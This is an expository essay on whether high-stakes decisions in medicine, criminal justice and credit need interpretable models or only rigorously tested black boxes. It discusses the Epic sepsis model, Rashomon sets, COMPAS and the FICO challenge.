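Some researchers think a hospital should use whichever model does best in rigorous tests on patients like its own, without requiring the model to be interpretable or explained. *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a blog post on the philosophy of statistics, presents the dispute as a choice between explaining black boxes and testing them.

Most of these researchers write about medicine, and they distrust post hoc explanations as much as Rudin does. In a 2021 article in *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues say such explanations give doctors "ersatz understanding", a feeling that they understand the model better even if the explanation isn't faithful. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation, and an explanation may mislead people investigating a mistake. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current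 approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, describe how explanations can fail doctors deciding about an individual patient. They recommend rigorous validation as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations.

Rudin would replace the black box because of these defects. These authors would keep it and drop the explanation, partly because they have different data in mind. Babic and colleagues are thinking mainly of images and genetic sequences, where insisting on interpretable models would mean giving up deep learning. They accept, citing Rudin, that complex models may not do much better on structured data with meaningful features. On such data, the dispute is mostly about whether readability is worth anything once a model has passed its tests.

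The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability stands in for other goals, which people can pursue directly. If a court worries that a model discriminates, for example, it can count the false alarms among black and white defendants. It would have to do this even for a rule list, because a list that never mentions race can still use features that correlate with it. But people can test only for problems they have thought of. Someone reading the three-rule list from Broward County may notice, without looking for it, that a woman's prediction changes on her 21st birthday.

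### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

In 2019 another philosopher, Alex John London, compared opaque models with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers stopped a trial of beta-carotene and retinol early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took them developed more cancer than those who didn't. London concludes that in medicine a test is usually better evidence than a theory of why something should work. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless they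 bring some benefit that makes up for their errors.

London's examples, though, are about explanations of disease. Rudin uses "explanation" for an account of how a model works, not of how the world works. A doctor needs no theory of sleep apnea to see that someone entered the wrong age in a points score. London replies that people who can read a model tend to mistake its correlations for causes. The best-known example used to argue for readability is a pneumonia model that treated asthma as lowering the risk of death. London thinks it instead shows the danger of using a model for a decision that nobody has validated it for.

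London wants each model to have a list of approved tasks, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it is approved for. He also wants developers to test the model on several datasets, find out where it becomes inaccurate, and compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measures patients' health. Hospitals would then keep auditing it. A company that reports only an AUC on its own held-out data would fail London's standard as well as Rudin's.

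Grote and Buchholz, in *Shaking up the dogma*, quote London's statement of the trade-off but think the trade-off is often avoidable. They argue that once someone specifies where a model will be used and what for, either one model will be both accurate and interpretable enough, or one option will be clearly better.

### What a trial of a model would involve

In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random which patients get a drug, so the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment. If clearly fewer people die in the group that got the drug, the drug is almost certainly the reason. A hospital could test a predictive model in the same way by showing doctors the model's warnings for a randomly chosen half of the patients and hiding them for the other half.

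Measuring patients' outcomes tests the model and the doctors together. A model could predict an illness very well and still save nobody, because doctors had already started treatment or ignored its warnings. Testing it on held-out records wouldn't show this. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* treats accurate prediction, faithful explanation, users' comprehension and benefit to patients as separate properties, each of which needs its own evidence.

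Babic and colleagues point out that many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe. Doctors rely on approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and on other experts' scrutiny, and the article argues that they could trust a model on the same basis. But it also reports that the FDA had cleared most AI-based medical devices through a route called 510(k), which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who trusts such a device because the FDA cleared it is relying on much less evidence than she probably imagines. Babic and colleagues want regulators to put more weight on trials, at least for some higher-risk devices.

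Few studies take even the easier step of external validation, which means testing a model on data from elsewhere. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in high-impact medical informatics journals include it.

The comparison with drugs has another weakness. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in a trial, as London acknowledges, but a pill contains the same compound in every hospital. A predictive model depends on how a hospital keeps its records, which tests its doctors order and how soon the results arrive, all of which can change even if the model does not.

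### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often gave false alarms, and that Epic disputed the study.

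Much of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Results also vary by hospital. External tests of the model have found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

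Outsiders discovered the problem by testing the model, without seeing its formula. This is good evidence for London's side, but the model was a black box because Epic kept the formula secret. The formula was a penalised logistic regression, which is usually among the easier kinds of model to read. It used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors give antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a warning that depends on them may come too late to be useful. A doctor who could read the formula might have noticed this before her hospital switched the model on, although she couldn't have worked out the AUC from it.

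Epic released a second version in 2022, this time using boosted trees. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. For each system, they found the score, on a scale of 0 to 100, above which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
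|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A doctor in Michigan who used Emory's threshold of 37 would miss more cases than one who used the local threshold. The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth, but a warning was more likely to be right in Oregon because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

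The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. In Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria before then, and the study left them out. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it catches about 42% of all cases.

The new version beat the old one at all four health systems, where the old one's AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This is weak evidence that boosted trees are better than logistic regression, because much else had changed. Each system had tuned the new version to its own past patients, while the old one used fixed coefficients. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic had also trained the new version on the clinical definition of sepsis that the 2026 study used to score both versions.

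A model already in use can affect the records used to test it. The study counted an infection as suspected if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A warning may prompt a doctor to do both, so a false alarm can count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues say that this may have inflated the model's accuracy and that there is no standard solution. They were somewhat reassured that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version arrived. Running both versions without showing doctors the warnings would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals depended on the warnings. A drug trial that counts deaths avoids this problem, because a death is recorded the same way whether or not the patient was prescribed the drug.

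The 2026 study didn't measure whether the model saves lives. Randomised trials of sepsis warnings are possible. Wong and colleagues cite one from 2022 on how promptly emergency patients got antibiotics. But hospitals commonly install such tools without first checking them on their own patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan researchers published their result.

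### An error that a random split hides

Testing can also make a model seem safer than it is. John Zech and colleagues found that a neural network for chest X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital and scanner an image came from. Rudin mentions this network because it had picked up on the word "portable".

An invented example shows how much this can inflate a result. Hospitals X and Y each supply 1,000 images, and 30% of the patients at X have pneumonia, compared with 2% at Y. A network that has learned only to tell the two hospitals apart gives every image from X a high score and every image from Y a low one. Its AUC on both hospitals together is 0.76, because most patients with pneumonia are at X and most patients without it are at Y. Testing on randomly held-out images would give about the same figure, since those images come from the same two hospitals. At a third hospital, where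 the network would give every image the same score, the AUC would be 0.5.

An analyst could catch this error without a third hospital by calculating the AUC separately for X and Y, which would be 0.5 for both. But she would first have to suspect that the hospital mattered, and another model might rely on the scanner or the position of a label instead. Testing at a new hospital is better because it can expose shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Many developers skip this test. The review *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* found that several studies with good accuracy had used only internal data or past records from a single organisation.

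In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works in new places. Developers who can't see that a model relies on a scanner label may find out only after a hospital has used it on patients.

### When there is no result to test against

This position rests on what philosophers call *computational reliabilism*, the view that people can justifiably believe a system's outputs if the system is reliable, even if nobody understands how it works. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) defend a version for astronomy in which scientists should trust opaque machine learning only where other methods provide independent checks. Hospitals have such a check when doctors later confirm or rule out a diagnosis, but courts often lack one because nobody finds out whether a defendant held in jail would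 have been arrested again if released.

Sometimes people don't agree on what a good result would be. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle describes the algorithm the UK government used to assign school grades when the pandemic prevented exams. There were no exam results to compare its grades with. It lowered the grades teachers had predicted for many thousands of pupils, especially at state schools in poorer areas, and the government dropped it after a few days of uproar. Once the formula was public, the reason for this disparity was easy to see. The formula gave most weight to matching each school's past results but left out small classes, which are common at expensive private schools.

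Publishing the formula earlier would probably have exposed this flaw. But Coyle thinks the deeper problem was that the government never openly stated its aim of preventing grade inflation, which conflicted with fairness to individual pupils. She expects accountability for complex models to depend mostly on monitoring their results, and adds that governments do surprisingly little systematic monitoring of any policy.

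Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about who gets something scarce. If a model's predictions of kidney damage determined which patients got scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules that people can know in advance. That reasoning seems to apply to bail and parole too, where Rudin most wants interpretable models.

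## Why an equally accurate simple model may or may not exist

Babic and colleagues would give up a little accuracy for clear rules, but Rudin thinks people rarely have to. As part of her case, she and her colleagues have tried to explain mathematically why, on much tabular data, we can expect some simple model to be about as accurate as the best complex one, even before looking for it.

### The Rashomon set

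Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into something measurable. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees of depth seven, and let L(f) be the loss of model f on the training data, such as the share of people it misclassifies. If f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set is

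{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

or every model in the class whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models in F that belong to this set. Suppose F contains 10 million trees, the best one misclassifies 32% of defendants, and 5,000 trees misclassify at most 33%. With ε = 0.01, the Rashomon set has 5,000 members and the ratio is 0.05%.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) similarly defines the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as the case where none of the accurate models is interpretable. Whether the trade-off exists therefore depends on ε, which the analyst chooses.

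### From many good models to a simple one

Scoring systems show why a large Rashomon set helps. A scoring system can only give a feature a whole number of points, while a linear model can give it any number. Suppose giving a feature b points produces a loss of 0.5 + 0.1(b − 1.4)², as in the earlier example of cutting planes. With ε = 0.02, the Rashomon set runs from about 0.95 to 1.85 points, which includes the whole number 1. If the loss rose ten times as steeply, the set would run from about 1.26 to 1.54 and contain no whole number. An interval at least one point long always contains a whole number, wherever the best value is.

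Semenova and her colleagues proved a general version, in which simple models take the place of whole numbers. They assumed that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ of it, and that models close together have similar losses. The Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as non-overlapping balls of radius δ that can fit inside it.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about simple neighbours. If every good complex model has a simple neighbour, then so does the best one, and if δ is small, that neighbour must be nearly as accurate. The theorem won't persuade someone who doubts that any short tree can predict sepsis nearly as well as boosted trees, because she is doubting this assumption. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) call the assumption reasonable in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, partly because any set of boosted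 trees is equivalent to one deeper tree, though that tree may be much too big to read.

Semenova and colleagues also tested the idea on 38 public datasets in their 2019 paper. They estimated the Rashomon ratio for trees of depth seven, with ε = 0.05, and trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees. All five performed within about five percentage points of each other wherever the ratio was large, but only sometimes performed alike where it was small. This suggests an easy check, which is to train several very different kinds of model and look for a simple one if they perform about equally well. But a gap of five percentage points can mean 50 more wrong predictions per thousand people, which a hospital might well consider a large loss.

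A "large" ratio in these tests was about 10⁻³⁷ percent. Ratios are this small because a tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, which can be labeled yes or no in about 3 × 10³⁸ ways, nearly all of them nonsensical. The ratio is therefore useful for comparing datasets, but its size means little by itself.

### Why noise should help simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that Rashomon ratios are often large because outcomes are noisy, meaning they depend partly on chance.

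Noise limits every model's accuracy. Suppose a complicated rule predicts arrests perfectly and a simple one is right for 90% of people. Now let chance reverse each outcome with a probability of 30%. The complicated rule is then right for 70%, and no model can do better. The simple rule is right for

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

so the gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to four. With ε = 0.05, the simple rule used to be outside the Rashomon set and is now inside it.

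The 2023 paper is mainly about what happens when an analyst has limited data. Its argument has four steps:

1. *Noise makes a model's loss more variable.* In the example, the simple rule's error rate rises from 10% to 34%, so the variance of its loss on one person rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.22. This step is a theorem when chance reverses each outcome independently with the same probability, below one half. The paper also proves it for some less uniform kinds of noise.
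2. *Results on the training data become a worse guide to new cases.* A second theorem gives an upper limit on how much worse a good model can do on new cases than in training, and this limit rises with the variance. A higher limit doesn't prove that the difference itself grows.
3. *The analyst switches to simpler models.* She sees that her model does worse on held-out data and tries, for example, shallower trees. This is a claim about how analysts behave. In simulations on four datasets, adding noise reduced the depth at which CART trees did best on held-out data.
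4. *A larger share of the simpler models are good.* Semenova and colleagues measured this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. With so many good models in the simpler class, one of them may be simpler still.

One of the assumptions in the fourth step is hard to satisfy on noisy data. It requires each leaf of every tree in the Rashomon set to classify more people correctly than incorrectly, by a margin of at least ε times the sample size. A full tree of depth six has 64 leaves. With ε = 0.01, the margins add up to at least 64% of the sample, so the tree must classify at least 82% of people correctly. The Broward County rule lists classified 66.5% correctly, about the same as the other models tested, so the proof could not cover such trees on data like these.

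Experiments provide more direct evidence. Semenova and colleagues reversed up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets and counted the good decision trees of depth four. On average, they found more good trees when they reversed more outcomes. They acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets comes mostly from experiments like this one.

### Listing every good tree

TreeFARMS, an algorithm introduced in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022), made it possible to count the trees. It finds every sparse tree whose error, plus a penalty for its leaves, is within a chosen margin of the best. Running an algorithm such as GOSDT on many random subsets of the data mostly produces the same few trees or trees outside this margin. Of the methods the paper compared, only TreeFARMS is guaranteed to find all the trees within it.

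Rudin, Zhong and colleagues show a set of 1,365 trees for COMPAS data. From such a set, an analyst can keep, for example, only the trees in which predicted risk never falls as prior arrests rise. The trees can also differ in the features they use.

TreeFARMS compares each tree with the best sparse tree, so finding many good trees doesn't show that any of them is as accurate as a black box. If boosted trees are three points more accurate than the best sparse tree on held-out cases, finding a thousand near-optimal sparse trees doesn't remove that difference. TreeFARMS can therefore check whether many good simple models exist, but testing Rudin's claim also requires comparing them with a well-tuned black box.

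### Restricting the choice of models

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid having to define interpretability. They treat it as a restriction, so that the analyst must choose from a smaller set of models that somebody has judged readable. A model's expected error on new cases then has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

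Approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve. Restricting the class to interpretable models can't reduce it, because those models were already in the class. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data. A smaller class often reduces it, because it has fewer ways to fit patterns that arose by chance. Requiring interpretability lowers accuracy only if it raises approximation error by more than it reduces estimation error.

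A hypothetical machine with ten switches and a light can produce every result. The readable model can use only one switch. The complex model makes a separate prediction for each of the 1,024 combinations of switches, based on what the light usually did for that combination in the training data. In some rows of the table, the light has a 30% chance of doing the opposite of what it should.

| What turns the light on | Noise | Training rows | Readable model | Complex model |
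|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch 1 | none | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Switch 1 | 30% | 1,024, one per combination | 70% | 58% |
| An odd number of switches | none | 100,000 | 50% | 100% |
| An odd number of switches | 30% | 100,000 | 50% | 70% |

When switch 1 controls the light and there is no noise, the restriction doesn't reduce accuracy. With noise and only one training row per combination, it improves accuracy by 12 points. The complex model memorises the light's state in each row, so it is right only if the light follows switch 1 in both the training row and the new case, or in neither, which happens 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. With 100,000 rows, it would have about 98 examples of each combination and be right about 70% of the time, like the simple model. Noise therefore gives simple models an advantage mainly when data are scarce.

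When a light depends on whether an odd number of switches are on, no single switch helps predict it, and restricting the analyst to a simple model lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points. Noise narrows the gap to 20 points, but collecting more data doesn't close it.

The rule "Is an odd number of switches on?" is readable, but it isn't one of the permitted models. Adding it after seeing the data would break Dziugaite and colleagues' assumption that nobody uses the training data to decide which models count as readable.

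Dziugaite and colleagues also point out that a readable model may exist but be impractical to find. Their example is a rule that predicts yes if all the conditions in any one of three lists are met. A fast algorithm can learn an equivalent rule that is much longer and harder to read. But if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no fast algorithm can always learn the rule in its three-list form.

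### When simplifying also makes a rule less fair

Simplifying a model can reduce equity as well as accuracy. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) consider a college or employer that ranks applicants and admits those at the top. They judge a ranking by its *efficiency*, the average merit of those admitted, and its *equity*, the share of those admitted from a disadvantaged group. A simple rule ignores some features, so applicants who match on the remaining features all get the same score, which is their average merit.

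For every such rule, there is provably another that does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate.

Suppose a college ignores essays and has 150 applicants with good grades. Of the 100 from the advantaged group, 80 wrote strong essays, compared with 20 of the 50 from the disadvantaged group. Applicants with strong essays have a merit of 10 and the others 5. If the college picks 50 applicants at random, their average merit is 8.3 and about 17 come from the disadvantaged group. If it admits the 20 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays and then fills the remaining 30 places at random, average merit rises to 8.8 and about 27 come from the disadvantaged group.

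Ignoring essays also gives the college a reason to discriminate. Average merit is 9 in the advantaged group and 7 in the other, so a college that wants the best students but can't see essays would favour the advantaged group. If it read the essays, group membership would add no information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment in which racial gaps in callbacks grew after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

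The proof assumes that the true merit of each kind of applicant is known and doesn't depend on group membership once all the features are known. It also assumes that the disadvantaged group becomes scarcer with each higher level of merit, and that different kinds of applicant differ in merit.

Rudin could reply that courts and lenders don't know anyone's true merit or risk and have to estimate it from noisy data, so a complex rule may separate people by differences that aren't real. The theorem also doesn't establish the size of the improvement, which may be negligible if the simple model is nearly as accurate as the best one. The better rule may also be readable. In the college example, it is a short rule list, although it uses group membership, which some institutions may not be allowed to consider.

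A more general version of the theorem also covers complicated rules that ignore group membership and give the same score to applicants of different merit. Boosted trees trained without the essays would have the same problem as a short points score. The result is therefore a stronger argument against leaving out informative features than against readability. Very sparse models are still affected, because they drop rarely useful features first, even if such a feature is the only way some applicants can show their ability.

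### Where the accuracy cost should be small or large

In 2025, Rudin gave two conditions under which accuracy and simplicity shouldn't conflict. The data must be noisy enough, and simple models must be able to approximate the complex ones well. A simple model should therefore lose the least accuracy when chance strongly influences the outcome and a few meaningful features have mostly separate effects, especially if there are few training rows. Predicting rearrest from age and criminal history seems to fit this description.

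A simple model should lose the most accuracy when the inputs almost completely determine the outcome, but only in combination, and there are enough data to learn how they combine. Recognising objects from raw pixels is an example. None of the theorems predicts how many points of accuracy a particular hospital or lender would lose, so each would have to measure it.

The amount of noise also depends on what information the dataset includes. An arrest that looks random given someone's age and criminal record might be more predictable from a complete case file, which would contain more information for a black box to use.

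The theory helps least when outcomes are noisy and the inputs are raw and numerous, such as when a model predicts cancer years ahead from a mammogram. Chance limits any model's accuracy, but complicated patterns in the image may still contain information that a short list of features would miss.

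## What happened in recidivism, credit and hospital prediction

Researchers have measured in several real cases how much accuracy a court, lender or hospital would lose by using a readable model, a loss that can't be predicted from theory. The best-known case involves COMPAS, the secret risk score used in many American courts, and it supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it.

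### COMPAS against very short models

In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organisation, published the COMPAS scores and later arrests of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of rearrest within two years, and Angelino and colleagues did the same when they compared COMPAS with short rule lists learned by CORELS. The rule lists and COMPAS were about equally accurate. COMPAS was right for 66.0% of people on average and the rule lists for 66.5%, but both figures varied by nearly two points across the ten test samples.

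Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, needed even less information. They fitted a linear model to age and number of previous convictions. It was right for 67% of defendants and COMPAS for 65%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). A version with seven features did no better, at 66.6% in Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

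In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their two-feature model on the same people, which would inflate its measured accuracy. Dressel and Farid had tested it on defendants held out from training, and a model with two features has very little capacity to overfit. But those defendants came from the same county and years as the training data, an advantage that COMPAS didn't have.

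equivant also objected to the claim that COMPAS uses 137 features. It said that most of the 137 items on the questionnaire assess a defendant's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, later found something similar in the company's documentation. The score for violent crime is a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and three subtotals, for history of violence, education and work, and past noncompliance. Each subtotal combines several answers from the questionnaire.

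They checked this formula against the Broward data. The formula implies that age has the same effect every year, so the lowest scores at each age should fall on a straight line, but the data showed a bend. For the general score, each extra year lowered the total by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 from 33 to 50, and 0.021 after that. They concluded that COMPAS is probably an additive model with a curve for age. The company answered that its published formula was informal and, according to *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), also described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set of transformed features.

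If so, COMPAS is a black box only because it is secret. A three-rule list that matches it is good evidence that courts don't need a secret formula, but since COMPAS would also be a simple model, the match provides no evidence that short models can perform as well as boosted trees or neural networks.

The smaller number of inputs also weakens Rudin's argument about typing errors. She and her co-authors wrote in 2020 that the violence score depends on at most 26 of the 137 items. At the 1% error rate she assumed, about 23% of forms would contain a mistake in those items, instead of 73%.

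### What was wrong with the Broward data

ProPublica's file contains too many people who were rearrested. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, traced this to a mistake in applying the two-year cutoff. ProPublica collected criminal records up to the end of March 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. It correctly dropped people scored after that date who had no new arrest, but it kept 998 who did. Removing them lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

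Barenstein found that this correction hardly changes the accuracy of COMPAS, which is about 65%. But it raises the accuracy of predicting no arrest for everybody from 54.9% in ProPublica's file to 63.8% in the corrected one. The lead of COMPAS over that baseline is therefore one or two points, down from ten. The two-feature model came from the same ProPublica file, so its lead probably shrinks too, although retraining it on the corrected data might recover some of the loss.

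The share of correct yes-or-no predictions is also a crude way to compare models. In the Broward County sample that Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) used in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, only 11% of people were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS and a logistic regression were both right for 89% of people, the same share one would get by predicting that nobody would be rearrested.

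Lin and colleagues then used records from two other states, which included ten more risk factors, such as employment and drug use. Adding them to a logistic regression barely changed the share of correct predictions but improved the AUC. The model ranked people better, even though very few of them had a predicted risk above 50%. Dressel and Farid's finding that two features are enough may therefore be partly due to measuring the share of correct predictions, and to using a dataset with few other useful features. A logistic regression with fifteen risk factors is still fairly readable, so this result is stronger evidence against extremely sparse models than against Rudin's argument.

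The Broward data nevertheless became a standard benchmark. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues complain that researchers use such datasets to show that their algorithms work well, without considering the complexities of criminal justice.

### Rearrests in other places

A fair test of Rudin's claim has to compare interpretable models with black boxes built by machine learning. Criminologists had been using such black boxes for years. *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) lists random forests that predicted domestic violence, misconduct in prison, and murders by people on probation or parole.

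Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, ran such a test on data from Broward County and Kentucky. They counted a person as reoffending only if a new charge led to a conviction. They predicted six types of crime over both six months and two years, for a total of twelve outcomes. The black boxes were not significantly better than the best readable models on any of them. Several readable models, including a RiskSLIM score and an EBM, also beat COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, a published points score that courts in several states use.

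Rudin was one of the authors, and "not significantly better" doesn't rule out a small difference. But this is much more relevant evidence than the comparison with COMPAS. *Rethinking recidivism through a causal lens* (2020), by other researchers, had similar results. It compared logistic regression with random forests and two other methods on data from four states, and logistic regression had the highest AUC in all four. Logistic regression did less well on yes-or-no predictions, coming first in one state and within a percentage point of the best method in two others. The comparison did not include boosted trees, which are often the strongest black box on tabular data.

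Wang and colleagues also found that models trained in one place tended to do worse in the other. They recommend training a separate model for each location and updating it over time. A county that copied the three-rule list from Broward could read the model but would have little reason to think it accurate.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 Google, several universities and the credit-scoring company FICO held the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. They released the credit histories of about 10,000 people who had applied for loans secured on their homes. Entrants had to train a black box to predict who would fall behind on payments, then explain how it worked.

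A team led by Rudin at Duke spent a week or two with the data and found that deep neural networks and classical linear models differed in accuracy by less than 1%. They decided the problem didn't need a black box and broke the rules by entering an interpretable model.

The credit model has two layers. It sorts 23 features into ten groups, such as late payments and recent applications for credit. In the first layer, a small additive model converts each group into a risk between 0 and 1. The second layer multiplies each risk by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a final risk. If an applicant's late payments produce a risk of 0.8 and that group has a weight of 1.5, they contribute 1.2 to the total. A loan officer can see that late payments are the main problem, then open that group to find out which ones.

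This model is harder to follow than an ordinary additive one, because the effect of a feature depends on the others in its group. Once two missed payments have pushed the group's risk close to 1, a third adds little. One of the 23 features was a ready-made risk estimate that combined other information about the applicant. Nobody could see how it was calculated, so a model that uses it is only partly interpretable.

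The team's model matched the accuracy of the best black box to within sampling error. That is a success for a model built in a few weeks, but 10,000 applicants are too few to distinguish a loss of one percentage point from no loss. For a bank with a million applicants, a loss of that size would mean 10,000 more wrong predictions. The result supports Rudin's claim that any loss is small, but leaves open whether a large lender should care about it.

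The judges did not choose Duke's entry as the winner, and the rules prevented them from trying its interactive display. FICO evaluated the entries separately and gave the team a special award. Before announcing the results, the organisers asked the audience to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% chance of killing the patient and an unexplainable robot with a 2% chance. All but one voter chose the robot. Rudin objected that the options did not include a robot that was both accurate and understandable.

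### Asthma and pneumonia

The idea that a hospital should be able to read its model owes much to a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that the most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

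Pneumonia patients who also had asthma did do better than the average pneumonia patient, because doctors knew they were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital used the prediction to decide whom to send home, these patients would lose the care that had lowered their risk. The researchers could have corrected the neural network's handling of asthma, but they worried that it had learned similar patterns nobody had noticed, so they used logistic regression instead.

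Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with records of 14,199 patients and an additive model that included some terms for pairs of features.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |

The additive model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, as do chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, but doctors could now see these terms. Asthma is a yes-or-no feature, so its term has just two values, one for patients with asthma and one for those without. An analyst can set both to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the prediction, or ask an expert to change the values so that asthma raises the risk.

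The records contain few asthmatics who didn't get the extra care, so neither correction recovers the true risk, and any new height an expert chooses for the asthma term is an informed guess.

This case shows why results on held-out records are not enough to judge a model. The asthmatics in those records had also received intensive care and survived, so the corrected model would probably score slightly worse on them. A trial that used the model to decide who went home could reveal the mistake, but only by putting asthmatics at risk. Reading the model is cheaper and safer, if the reader knows how hospitals treat asthma.

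The hospital could have used a readable model to find such problems without using it for predictions. In the 1990s, the researchers found the asthma pattern by reading one model and worried that another had learned it too. A hospital could train an additive model just to look for strange patterns, then test whether its black box had learned the same ones. That would catch the asthma pattern, but it could miss one that only the black box had learned.

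### A seizure score that doctors can remember

Some patients in intensive care have seizures that nobody can see from the bedside. Doctors detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain, but hospitals don't have enough equipment and trained staff to monitor everyone for days. In 2017 a group of neurologists, working with Ustun and Rudin, published a score called 2HELPS2B, which RiskSLIM had learned from 5,427 recordings. The name is a reminder of its six lines:

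- a rhythmic or periodic pattern faster than 2 per second: 1 point
- isolated epileptic discharges: 1 point
- any of three particular patterns that doctors associate with seizures: 1 point
- extra features superimposed on a pattern: 1 point
- a previous seizure: 1 point
- brief bursts of rhythmic discharges: 2 points

A patient with no points has a risk of about 5%, rising to 12% with one point, 27% with two and 50% with three. A later validation study suggested that about an hour of monitoring is enough for patients with no points, while those with two or more need at least a day. The developers estimated that using the score cut the average monitoring time per patient by more than 60%, so hospitals could monitor many more patients with the same equipment. That estimate did not come from a randomised trial, but few of the models in this debate have any evidence of use in hospitals.

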